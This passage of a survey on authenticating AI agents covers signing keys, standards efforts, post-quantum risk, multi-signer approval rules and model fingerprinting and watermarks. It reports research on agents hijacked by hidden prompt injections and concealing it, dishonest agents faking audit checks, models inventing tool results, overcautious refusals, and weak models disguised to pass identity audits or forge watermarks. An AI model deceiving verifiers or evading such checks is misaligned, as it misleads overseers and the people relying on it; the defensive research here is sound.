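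The system's security proof covers less than it seems to. Xu and colleagues allow the adversary to control an agent that misreports its condition. They argue that to cheat the conversation check, the adversary would have to forge a signature or find two conversations with the same hash. But a dishonest agent has its own signing key and knows what both sides have said, so it can hash and sign the expected conversation while its model works from a different one. It could also give the test task to a more capable agent and sign the answer. The checks are good at detecting faults in an honest agent, such as lost memory, but much weaker against a dishonest one.

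### Keys that cannot leave the machine

Every system so far depends on the agent's private key staying secret. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator would keep the key in secure hardware that can sign with it but cannot export it. The idea comes from passkeys, which replace passwords for people. A passkey works only on the website the user created it for, and the browser identifies the website, so a convincing fake page cannot trick the user into signing in.

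In Ganesan's design, a separate program controls the hardware keys, and neither the language model nor anything it starts can read them. For the reimbursement, it would work like this:

1. The finance agent's machine creates a key for the payment service alone and sends evidence of how well the hardware protects it.
2. A manager uses her own passkey to sign a *mandate*, which lists the services and actions allowed to the agent, an expiry date, and any actions that need fresh approval.
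3. When the agent wants to pay, the surrounding software reads the service's address from the live connection. The model cannot choose the address, so an attacker's website cannot persuade it to sign in there.
4. The authenticator checks the mandate. For a routine payment it signs at once, and for a risky one it first sends the exact details to the manager's phone.
5. The payment service checks the signature, the mandate and any approval. It also checks a counter that must rise with every request. A counter that fails to rise suggests that someone has cloned the key, and the service cancels it.

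This addresses the problem of copies, because a second copy of the finance agent on another machine would need its own key and mandate. A mandate may also let the agent delegate, but only if the delegate's permissions are no broader and its key is equally well protected.

Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents he reviews and contained the other two, but he has not built a full version or measured anything. On most desktop computers, hardware can prevent malware from copying a key but cannot identify which program requested a signature. Ganesan relies on software for that, and an attacker with administrator rights could defeat that software. The manager's approval is then the last safeguard, and it works only if she reads the request.

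### Signed web requests

Agents have usually identified themselves to websites with a line of text naming their software, which any program can copy. Web Bot Auth replaces this text with a cryptographic signature. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a fixed location on its own domain. The agent signs parts of each request and states where to find the key, which the website fetches to check the signature. The internet company Cloudflare has promoted the method, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way.

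This is the easiest of the designs to adopt because the website needs no account with the operator and no blockchain, but it also proves the least. The site can verify that a request came from an OpenAI agent, but not who sent the agent or what that person authorized. If the agent signs only the website's name and an expiry time, someone who obtains the signed headers could attach them to a different request to the same site until they expire. Signing the full address, the content and a nonce prevents this.

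### Cancelling credentials and protecting privacy

An identity system also needs a way to revoke keys, and it should not let companies that verify an agent's identity track the person behind it.

| Design | Who the receiver must trust | How trust ends | What others can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE certificates | The company's central server and machine administrators | The certificate expires, by default within an hour | Little, if only the company's own systems see the name |
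| DIDs and verifiable credentials | The ledger and the credential issuers | The credential expires, or the operator replaces the agent's key | Companies that see the same DID can link the agent's activities |
| Agent Authenticator | The hardware or cloud provider, the local software and the human approver | The mandate expires, an administrator cancels it, or a hardware check fails | Evidence about the hardware may link one agent's accounts at different services |
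| Web Bot Auth | The operator and its domain | The operator removes the key, though websites may keep an old copy for a while | The operator's name, and possibly the user if each user has a separate key |

Giving keys short lifetimes is the simplest way to cancel them, because a stolen key expires even if nobody notices the theft. This is not enough for payments, since an intruder with the finance agent's key could send thousands of instructions in an hour. The payment tool also needs a way to block a key at once. Ganesan proposes that the company's login system send a signal that destroys the agent's keys as soon as someone cancels the agent's access.

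Verifiable credentials make revocation harder because the receiver can check them without contacting the issuer. This protects privacy, since the issuer does not learn where the agent uses its credential, but the receiver may not learn that the issuer has revoked it. Neither Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues describe a way for an issuer to cancel a credential before it expires. The World Wide Web Consortium, which standardised both DIDs and verifiable credentials, has a separate method for doing so. The issuer publishes a long list of bits, one for each credential, and the receiver downloads the whole list so that the issuer cannot tell which credential is being checked.

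A DID document contains no personal details, so Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues argue that it protects privacy. But if the employee's planner uses the same DID with a hotel, a railway and a clinic, the three can combine their records. Using a new DID for each company would prevent this, but the planner could then no longer carry its reputation from one to the next. Xu and colleagues leave privacy to future work, although their checks may reveal an agent's workload, tools and progress on a task.

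Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why anyone wants to identify agents and how identification affects the people they act for. The answer depends on the receiver. A payment tool needs to know exactly which agent is calling and for whom, but a website that only wants to limit automated traffic does not need the user's name.

### Unfinished standards

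Most of these parts already exist, but no finished standard specifies how to combine them for agents. NIST began asking how to do this in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE to agents. They asked, for example, whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task, and how companies should issue and revoke its keys. The first phase covers agents inside companies and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it would help with the planner and the finance agent but not with an unfamiliar translation agent.

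According to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, answered a separate NIST request about the security of AI agents. Its members wrote that agent systems expect more detailed answers from identity systems than those systems can yet provide. In October, NIST followed its August warning with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The project is meant to result in a practice guide with working examples.

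The most advanced document at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is the AI Identity Management System (AIMS). Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. The July version (IETF, 2026) describes how to apply WIMSE, OAuth and other existing standards to agents, and defines no new protocol. The IETF's WIMSE working group has since adopted it. The group will develop the text, but adoption does not mean that the IETF has approved it.

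Flanagan found that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. It came up in the OAuth and WIMSE groups and in an exploratory session on tracing what agents do with delegated authority. The number of competing documents is also a difficulty. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) notes that two independent proposals are both named AAuth. The table lists the main documents.

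| Document | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Combine existing identity standards for agents | Working group draft |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Let a company's login system decide which services an agent may reach | Working group draft |
| AAuth (Hardt) | Give each agent a key with which it signs every request | Proposal, now feeding into work at the OpenID Foundation |
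| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Extend OAuth for agents | Proposal |
| *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* | Set up independent identities and credentials for agents | Proposal |

The last of these comes from *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, by Ni and Liu (2026) of Huawei. Anyone may submit such a proposal to the IETF, and it expires after about six months unless it is renewed.

People in the field disagree about how much is missing. In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, contributors to AIMS argue that an agent is simply a workload and that the industry has "an assembly gap" instead of a standards gap. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that engineering alone will not close the gaps, and they call for basic research. The AIMS contributors are more convincing on authentication within a company, where SPIFFE already works. For chains of agents across companies, the evidence favours Otsuka and colleagues,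 since the available parts do not yet let the last receiver verify the chain. South and colleagues also worry that vendors may each build their own system, leaving developers to connect them one at a time.

Singapore has issued guidance for organisations instead of a protocol. Otsuka and colleagues list a January 2026 governance framework for agents, from the country's media development authority, and an October 2025 security addendum, from its cyber security agency. The addendum names identity spoofing as one of the threats and lists authentication controls.

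### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

Every design above assumes that nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics rather than in programming errors that a software patch could fix, and that they do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or say whether the weaknesses concern encryption, signatures or both.

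The announcement therefore does not show that any signature scheme used by agents is broken, but it does make it unwise to assume that today's schemes will last as long as the systems built on them. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues signed with Ed25519, and Xu and colleagues with ECDSA. Both schemes are widely used, and neither is among the post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect those standards, which rest on different mathematics.

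If someone broke a signature scheme, short-lived certificates would offer little protection. The forger would forge the central server's signature and issue himself a new certificate, rather than attack the finance agent's hourly key. Storing keys in hardware would not help either, because an attacker who can work out a signature from public information does not need to extract the key. A ledger of DIDs would give him a convenient list of public keys to attack.

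A forged login works only while receivers still accept the broken signature scheme, so replacing the scheme in time prevents the harm. With broken encryption, replacement can come too late, because an eavesdropper can record messages today and read them years later, once a weakness becomes known. Old signed records also remain at risk after a signature scheme is replaced. If a company keeps signed approvals as evidence of who authorized a payment, a forger could later create one with a false date. The company can guard against this by registering its records in a public log before the scheme fails.

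On 2 December, the US government urged organisations to move to post-quantum algorithms faster. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) records the support of eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, with critical systems first.

Agent systems can also switch to post-quantum signatures without a new identity protocol, because the signed tokens and certificates they use state which algorithm produced the signature. No agent-specific standard appears to require post-quantum signatures yet. The main practical obstacle is size. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes and its public key is 32 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, has 2,420-byte signatures and 1,312-byte public keys.

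The size of ML-DSA keys and signatures matters little for a certificate that an agent presents once per connection, but DPoP sends a public key and a new signature with every request. As text, an ML-DSA key and signature take up about 5,000 characters, compared with about 130 for Ed25519. If the access token also carries an ML-DSA signature, the total exceeds 8,000 characters, and some web servers reject headers that large by default. Designers could instead use mutual TLS, or have the service remember the agent's key so the agent doesn't have to send it each time.

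Even after the new signatures are added, a forger who can break the old scheme will use it as long as the payment tool still accepts it. Companies will have to upgrade every agent they want to keep and then refuse the old signatures. Email domains have been slow to take the equivalent last step with DMARC.

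## What a valid signature does not prove

If nobody has broken the signature scheme, stolen a key or replayed an old message, a valid signature proves to the payment tool that the finance agent signed the instruction to pay $100. It does not prove that a manager approved the expense or that the employee made the trip. The standard *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer. Verification does not include checking whether the statement is true, so receivers must apply their own rules before relying on it.

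### How a genuine agent comes to sign a false message

The agent that signed a message may be wrong. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposal for attaching evidence to agents' messages, notes that language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred. For example, a planner might report that it found an approval when its search had failed. Every later agent then starts from that error and can sign its own message in good faith.

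An attacker may also hijack the agent through text it reads, such as an instruction hidden in a receipt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack agents this way, using agents running on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and met set criteria for concealing it. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. They could see the agents' full conversations, which many real attackers could not. But a real attacker who can submit hundreds of receipts needs only one to work.

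Finally, the operator may be dishonest, like a translation company that signs invented translations. A more accurate or robust model would not protect against this, because the agent is doing what its operator wants.

### Delivery, authorization and execution

A false message causes a wrongful payment only if it reaches a tool that acts on it. Zhu and colleagues turn their distinction between delivering, approving and acting into three formal relations:

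- *Communication* covers which agents can deliver messages to which others.
- *Authorization* lists, for each protected action, the groups of signers whose joint approval is enough. If any two of Ana, Ben and Carla may approve an expense, the list contains three pairs.
- *Execution* covers which agents can ask the tool to act, and whether the tool checks for a valid proof before it does.

Changing one relation does not necessarily change the others. For example, a company that requires two signatures may gain nothing if an agent can reach the payment tool by a route that skips the signature check.

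The tool accepts a proof π when

Bind(π) and Fresh(π) and Q ⊆ S(π) for some approved group Q.

*Bind* means the signatures cover this exact claim and action, and *Fresh* means they are within their time limit. S(π) is the set of people or agents whose signatures are valid, so Ana counts once even if she signs twice. The formula contains no term for whether the claim is true.

An attacker who wants a valid proof of a false claim must control every member of an approved group. Zhu and colleagues call the size of the smallest such group the *authority cut*. It is one if any single manager may approve an expense, and two if two of three managers must approve it. If the company later lets its finance director approve expenses alone, the cut falls from two to one, even though the rule for managers stays the same.

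The authority cut is a reliable bound only if signers control their keys independently, nobody forges or shares a key, and honest signers never approve an unsupported false claim. The last assumption can easily fail. If a hijacked planner shows the same forged receipt to Ana and Ben and both sign, the attacker gets a valid proof of the false claim without compromising any signer.

### What models do with valid and invalid approvals

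The authority cut limits the proofs an attacker can build, but a model may request a payment without a valid proof. Zhu and colleagues varied the approval rule and the number of compromised signers in tasks where the official record contradicted the claim. The table shows how often two models requested the protected action.

| Model and approval rule | Authority cut | No signers compromised | One compromised | Two compromised |
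|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, one signer | 1 | 0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, two named signers | 2 | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, two of three | 2 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, one signer | 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, two named signers | 2 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, two of three | 2 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Claude never requested the action when the attacker controlled too few signers, while Nemotron requested it in 40.0% to 63.3% of those trials. A tool that checks proofs would refuse all of those requests. But Claude was too cautious under the two-of-three rule, requesting the action in only 0.8% of the trials where the claim was true.

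A separate test checked whether the tool would act on the false claims. The tool carried out the action in every trial where the compromised signers reached the authority cut, and in none where they fell short. The test used only Llama 4 Maverick, because Claude and Nemotron had failed preliminary checks that depended partly on their behaviour. The result confirms that the tool accepts a properly signed false claim, but it does not show how often other models would submit one.

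Authenticated delegation made Claude and Nemotron more likely to act but did not help them tell true claims from false ones. Their request rates for true and false claims never differed by more than 4.2 percentage points.

Labels that only described a claim's source had no uniform effect. Zhu and colleagues tested five versions of the same claims on three models, over 60 tasks. These are the rates at which the models requested the action when the claim was false:

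| What accompanied the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Words asserting authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| A verified source | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| An outdated or out-of-scope source | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Metadata unrelated to authority | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

With a verified source, Nemotron's requests on true claims fell from 56.7% to zero, so its drop to zero on false claims may not reflect good judgement. Irrelevant metadata also had a large effect on Nemotron, so it may have been reacting to the format. Claude was already at zero and Llama was close to 100%, so a label had little room to push either one further.

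Models can notice some defects in an approval. In another test, replaying an outdated proof reduced requests by 73.3 points with GPT-5.4, 40.0 with Claude and 33.3 with Nemotron, but only 3.3 with Llama. A flaw in the signature itself does not show in the text, so the tool's own check had to stop the requests that Nemotron and Llama made in more than half of trials with invalid proofs.

Unsigned text around a signed approval can also affect whether agents act wrongly. When the final message was identical, its route through the agents made no large difference in any of 27 comparisons. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, the rate of wrongful actions was 33.3 percentage points lower on one route than on another with GPT-5.4 and 16.7 points lower with Claude, but 6.7 points higher with Llama. Nearly all valid signatures survived the rewriting, so lost signatures explain little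 of the difference between routes.

All of these tasks were artificial, and the studies used different tasks and sets of models, so it would be a mistake to combine their percentages into an overall risk for a deployed system. Zhu and colleagues tried an experiment covering the whole route but excluded it after finding errors in how the intermediate agents forwarded messages.

### When a second signature adds little

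Suppose three agents review expenses, and an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each one. If the company relies on a single agent's signature, a false claim gets a valid proof with probability 0.05. Under a two-of-three rule, the attacker needs at least two agents. If the compromises are independent, the probability is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about one in 138. That makes the two-of-three rule nearly seven times as safe as one signer.

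Suppose that all three agents run on the same model and read the same receipt. A hidden instruction that hijacks one will probably hijack the others. If they always fail together, the probability goes back up to 0.05, and the extra signatures add no protection.

Most real systems fall in between. In a simple model, the agents all fail or all succeed together with probability *s*, and otherwise fail independently. The correlation between any two agents' failures is then *s*, and the two-of-three rule fails with probability 0.05*s* + 0.00725(1 − *s*).

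| Correlation (*s*) | Two of three | Three of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 1.15% | 0.60% |
| 0.5 | 2.86% | 2.56% |
| 1 | 5.00% | 5.00% |

Even a small correlation removes much of the benefit of a larger group. Adding signers cannot bring the risk below 0.05*s*, so beyond a certain point it is better to reduce *s*.

The hijacking competition suggests that *s* is well above zero for AI agents under attack, though how large it is remains unclear. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. Adding a weaker model as a second signer therefore helps little against an attacker who can already hijack the stronger one.

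Honest mistakes are correlated too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When the errors of *k* voters have an average correlation of φ, their votes are equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes. For the nine models, φ was 0.391, which gives 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have made all nine wrong on fewer than one.

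Newer models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all miss only about 2%. A company that tests its signers two at a time may therefore underestimate how often they will all be wrong. Seventeen problems is few, though, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

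Using models from different developers should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more strongly between models that share a developer or base architecture. They also correlate more strongly between more accurate models, so the benefit may shrink as models improve.

Different models can still be misled by the same evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models that voted on the outcomes of real events. When the DeepSeek model was wrong, the Llama model was also wrong 77.0% of the time, typically because the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Three models reviewing a forged receipt would likewise be relying on the same misleading evidence.

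The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in 2025 after attackers tricked its staff into signing the wrong transaction. Its wallet required several people to sign each transaction, but they all relied on the same web page to review it. NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the attackers altered this page and left the signature scheme alone. The page showed a routine transfer but sent a different transaction to the signers' hardware devices. According to BlockSec, a security firm, this gave the attackers three valid signatures. The signers could have caught the substitution by checking the transaction's full details on those devices, but *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM reports that they approved it without doing so.

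If the signing agents all read the same summary from the planner, they are in the same position as Bybit's signers. The reimbursement would be safer if one agent read the original receipt and an ordinary program looked up the approval in the company's ledger, since text hidden in the receipt cannot make that program sign.

### Evidence from a log the agent cannot write

Ghosh proposes a way to check an agent's report without asking more agents to vouch for it. In Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), an agent backs a claim about an event with records that somebody else wrote. If the planner tells the finance agent that a manager, Alice, approved the expense, it works like this:

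1. *A separate service records what the planner does.* The planner must send each tool call to an attesting signer, a service that it does not control. The signer holds the keys and records the call in a log similar to those used for Certificate Transparency, in which later changes are detectable.
2. *Somebody other than the planner reports the outcome.* Alice sends her answer directly to the signer. For other important calls, a separate program runs the tool and reports the result. If the planner runs a tool itself, the signer marks the result as the planner's own report.
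3. *The planner attaches the relevant records to its message.* The signer signs the message and supplies short proofs that the records are in the log.
4. *The finance agent's software checks the records.* It marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. The planner's own report can never make a claim proven.

The first version covers four kinds of claim: that a set of software tests passed, that a named person approved something, that a program connected to a certain internet host, and that a program wrote a certain file.

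Linking a record to a claim is difficult because agents choose the names of their own tool calls. An agent could label a harmless request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and later cite her approval as permission for a refund. PCM therefore requires linked records of Alice's answer, the question she received, and the action the question was about. The receiver can also require proof that the approval covers the current request, so that permission for a $5 refund can't be used for a $50 one.

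### Testing the protocol with 712 lies

Ghosh built 926 messages from real tool runs, approvals and file changes. Of these, 712 were lies, such as invented events, failures reported as successes, edited records and replayed messages. PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. The table compares PCM with other checks a receiver might make.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, of 712 | Honest messages accepted, of 83 |
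|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond plain A2A | 712 | 83 |
| The signature on the sender's agent card | 712 | 83 |
| A signature on each web request, with a replay check | 682 | 83 |
| That the cited records are in a trusted log | 550 | 83 |
| Signed payment mandates | 504 | 67 |
| The last three together | 365 | 67 |
| PCM | 10 | 69, plus 12 marked unproven |

Signing each web request stopped some replays, but a lying agent could still sign a new lie with its own key. A record could be in the log without supporting the claim. Checking payment mandates caught most false claims of authority, but the mandates contained no evidence about tests, hosts or files.

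Ghosh modelled these alternatives from their specifications, without running their software. Most were never meant to prove that a test passed, so the table is better read as a list of what they leave unchecked than as a ranking.

PCM missed two of the four targets that Ghosh had set in advance. It accepted at least one lie, when the target was none. It also proved 76 of 78 honest claims that had proper evidence, or 97.4%, when the target was at least 99%, and wrongly rejected two truthful reports of reaching a website that answered "page not found". It met the other two targets. PCM marked all 72 claims backed only by the agent's own report as unproven, and two separately written checking programs agreed on all 926 messages.

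The final figure of 10 lies also makes PCM look somewhat better than it is. In an earlier run, PCM accepted 23 of 687. Ghosh then fixed three flaws the test had exposed, added messages to test the fixes, and ran it again. Ghosh also chose the categories of lie, and a real attacker may think of others. PCM adds only a modest delay. Checking a message takes about a millisecond, though an honest sender must first wait about a second for the log to catch up.

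### Claims that a log cannot settle

The ten accepted lies all relied on genuine but outdated records. In five, tests had passed, somebody changed the code, and the tests then failed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender cited a version of a file that had since been overwritten. A receiver can refuse old records or, if it has a copy of the file, compare it with the evidence. Ghosh has also designed, but not tested, a message format that would include every later record from the same session, so that a sender could not leave out the failure.

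A sender also cannot prove that something did not happen. The planner could show that it submitted the $100 claim to one payment tool and withhold the record of submitting it to another. A successful test command also does not prove that the software works, since some commands finish without an error even when they run no tests.

The log cannot verify claims about things outside it. A record of Alice's approval proves that she approved the expense, even if the receipt that convinced her was forged. The log can prove that a translation agent wrote a certain file, but not that the translation is correct. It also doesn't show an agent's intentions. A hijacked agent can still request anything its permissions allow, although PCM requires those permissions to come from a person, expire within 24 hours and only become narrower as agents pass them on.

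PCM also depends on the attesting signer. Anyone who obtains its key can forge messages, permissions and records, so the arrangement has an authority cut of one. Outside witnesses can countersign the state of the log, which makes false records harder to introduce, but they do not countersign messages or permissions. Ghosh recommends running the signer on a different machine, or under different control, from the agents it records. This is practical within one company. But if the translation company runs both the agent and the signer, it can write whatever records it likes, so the planner's company would need an outside party to run the signer.

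For the $100 expense, the payment tool can check more directly by looking up the approval in the company's ledger just before it pays. This would also catch an approval that a manager has withdrawn. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining an independent check of the facts with authenticated sources and narrow permissions, though they did not test the combination. The planner has no such ledger for the Japanese receipt. It could pay a second company for another translation and compare the two, but if both companies use the same model, they may make the same mistake.

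## Recognising a model from its output

The planner's company cannot rely on two translation companies' claims about whether they use the same model, but it could try to identify each model from its translations. The receiver learns this kind of identifier by studying examples of a model's output, since no one issues it, and then judges how closely a new message resembles those examples.

### Fingerprints in text

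A model's fingerprint might be the words it prefers or the way it lays out an answer. To identify models by their fingerprints, a company collects replies from several known models and uses them to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new examples into the categories it has seen. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, notes that such classifiers can identify the source of a text with high accuracy.

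A classifier can choose only among the models in its training examples. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a serious limitation because the set of possible models keeps changing. The paper also shows that a dishonest host can hide the fingerprints developers use to prove a model is theirs. Forging a fingerprint is the reverse problem, since the forger wants the receiver to find one.

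### Six agents on a test website

Websites can fingerprint the agents that visit them. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website with small tasks, such as filling in a form, answering a quiz and finding a button that appears only when the mouse passes over a panel. They sent six agents through it 30 times each with the same instructions. Three were open-source programs (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern), which the researchers ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The other three were the agents of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers compared the agents with 30 people and three conventional web crawlers.

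The website recorded four layers of evidence. For each layer, the researchers trained a classifier on 29 runs per kind of visitor and tested it on the remaining run, repeating this until they had tested every run.

| Layer | What the website recorded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The intervals between requests | 85.7% |
| Connection | Technical settings sent when the encrypted connection opens | 76.7% |
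| Request headers | The browser's name, its language and similar details | 82.0% |
| Behaviour on the page | Mouse movements, key presses, clicks and scrolling | 100% |
| All four layers | Everything above | 100% |

The last two rows leave out the crawlers, which do not run the script that records behaviour.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini looked almost identical in their connections and headers, and the classifier never identified Gemini from its connections alone or its headers alone. Their mouse movements and typing distinguished them. Much of the variation between agents comes from how they read a page. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work from screenshots and typed one character at a time, while Skyvern put text into the form without pressing a key. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button.

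In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) reached a similar conclusion with seven browsing agents that booked flights, shopped and used a forum. Browser details helped little when several agents shared them, but typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from people and from each other. Wang's classifier detected all seven, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one.

The 100% figure from Kang and colleagues comes from 210 runs. Even under identical conditions, a perfect score on 210 runs is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.4%. Real conditions would vary much more than those in the test, where the agents all did the same tasks on the same site. The researchers did not test later versions of the agents, and they expect accuracy to fall as agents change.

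The paper also does not test an agent that is trying to imitate another. It argues that imitation would take a lot of work because the forger would have to match several layers at once. But three of the six agents are open-source, so a forger can run a genuine copy of one of them, such as Browser Use. The fingerprint will then correctly identify the software without revealing who is running it.

Some of the evidence reflects the computer an agent runs on rather than the agent itself. The order in which the agents offered encryption methods split them into two groups, probably because of their hardware. When the researchers removed features that might reveal the machine or network, the connection and header classifiers did slightly worse, but the behavioural one still made no mistakes.

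### A weaker model that passes as a stronger one

A company that rents out access to a model has a reason to fake its fingerprint. It can advertise an expensive model, serve a cheap one and keep the difference. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, tested whether such a provider could get past three audits that customers can run:

- *LLMmap* asks questions designed to reveal a model's identity and picks the likeliest of 52 models.
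- *LLM-idiosyncrasies* uses replies to ordinary chat questions to decide between the weak model and the strong one.
- *Model Equality Testing* compares a batch of replies with a batch from the genuine model and checks whether the same source could have produced both.

The researchers assumed that the provider controls the weak model and knows how the audit's classifier works and what kind of questions the audit asks, but not the exact questions. These assumptions favour the attacker, though the researchers argue that a credible audit has to publish its methods anyway. They trained weak models to resemble stronger ones from the same family. Each cell below shows how often the weak model passed before and after this training, with the genuine strong model's rate in brackets.

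| Audit | Gemma 1.1, 2B as 7B | Qwen2, 1.5B as 7B | Phi-3, mini as medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 12% → 95% (92%) | 4% → 76% (81%) | 6% → 80% (91%) |
| LLM-idiosyncrasies | 7% → 59% (99%) | 7% → 71% (99%) | 29% → 64% (77%) |
| Model Equality Testing | 7% → 23% (100%) | 33% → 40% (97%) | 43% → 60% (97%) |

LLMmap was almost useless against a weak model trained to imitate another model. Model Equality Testing worked better, but even before that training it failed to detect the weak model up to 43% of the time, because the researchers limited it to ten replies per audit.

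The table shows the best result from several trained versions for each audit, so the scores in a column may come from different versions. A combined system designed to pass all three audits passed LLMmap in 77% to 86% of trials, LLM-idiosyncrasies in 51% to 58%, and Model Equality Testing in 17% to 53%.

Imitating a stronger model from another family was much harder. Gemma posing as Qwen2 never passed LLMmap, and Qwen2 posing as Gemma passed it 6% of the time. The exception was LLM-idiosyncrasies, which both imitators passed in more than 95% of trials.

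Zhang and colleagues also explain mathematically why a small model can pass. Their proof considers a single layer of each model. An adjustment that takes little compute cannot make the weak layer match the strong one on every possible input, but it can exactly match the few aspects of the output that a simple classifier measures. An audit with a narrow set of questions has a similar weakness, because the imitator only has to match the strong model on questions of that kind.

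This suggests auditing with more questions. When Model Equality Testing used 50 questions with 20 replies to each, it rejected the imitators, although one Phi-3 version came close to passing. That audit takes 1,000 replies instead of ten, so most customers would not run it often.

A customer could also test a model's ability rather than its style, because the training did not make the weak models more capable. The disguised Gemma solved 8.7% of school mathematics problems, compared with 49.6% for the model it imitated. On 20 such problems, it would get about two right and the genuine model about ten. The scores for Phi-3 were closer, at 78.0% and 85.5%, so detecting that substitution would take hundreds of problems. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack only on small models from 2024.

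### How a watermark detector scores a text

Fingerprints arise by accident, but a developer adds a watermark on purpose. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the best-known design, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software running the model does the following:

1. Before each token, it uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The lists change as the text continues.
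2. It makes the green tokens somewhat more likely, so that the model picks them more often than it otherwise would.
3. Later, a detector with the same key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens.

If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked text of *T* tokens should contain about γ*T* green ones. The detector measures how far the actual count, *G*, exceeds this:

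z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical amount by which the count varies by chance. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the detector requires a score of at least 4. An unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a text of that length needs at least 129 to pass. About one in 30,000 unmarked texts would reach that number.

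Short messages cannot pass. If every token is green, this formula reduces to z = √*T*, so a text needs at least 16 tokens to score 4. A finance agent's instruction to pay $100 may be shorter than that. A watermark is better suited to a long report, but it still identifies only whoever holds the key, usually the model's developer.

*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) distinguishes watermarks that make certain tokens more likely from those that change how the software picks the next token. Google's SynthID is the second kind. Its detector also looks for a statistical pattern that would be unlikely without the key.

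### Forged watermarks

A watermark is meant to show that a particular model wrote a text, but another model trained on that text can pick up the mark. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) used this effect to forge watermarks. They assumed an attacker who can collect text from the marked model but does not know the watermark's key or design, or the model's internal probabilities. Training alone usually passed on only a weak mark, so the forgeries below added a step to strengthen it.

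The table shows how often the detector found the mark when the researchers set it to allow 1% false alarms.

| Watermark and type of text | Model imitated | Genuine marked text | Forged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, book reports | Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 70% |
| Green list, book reports | Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 99% |
| Green list, creative writing | Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 93% |
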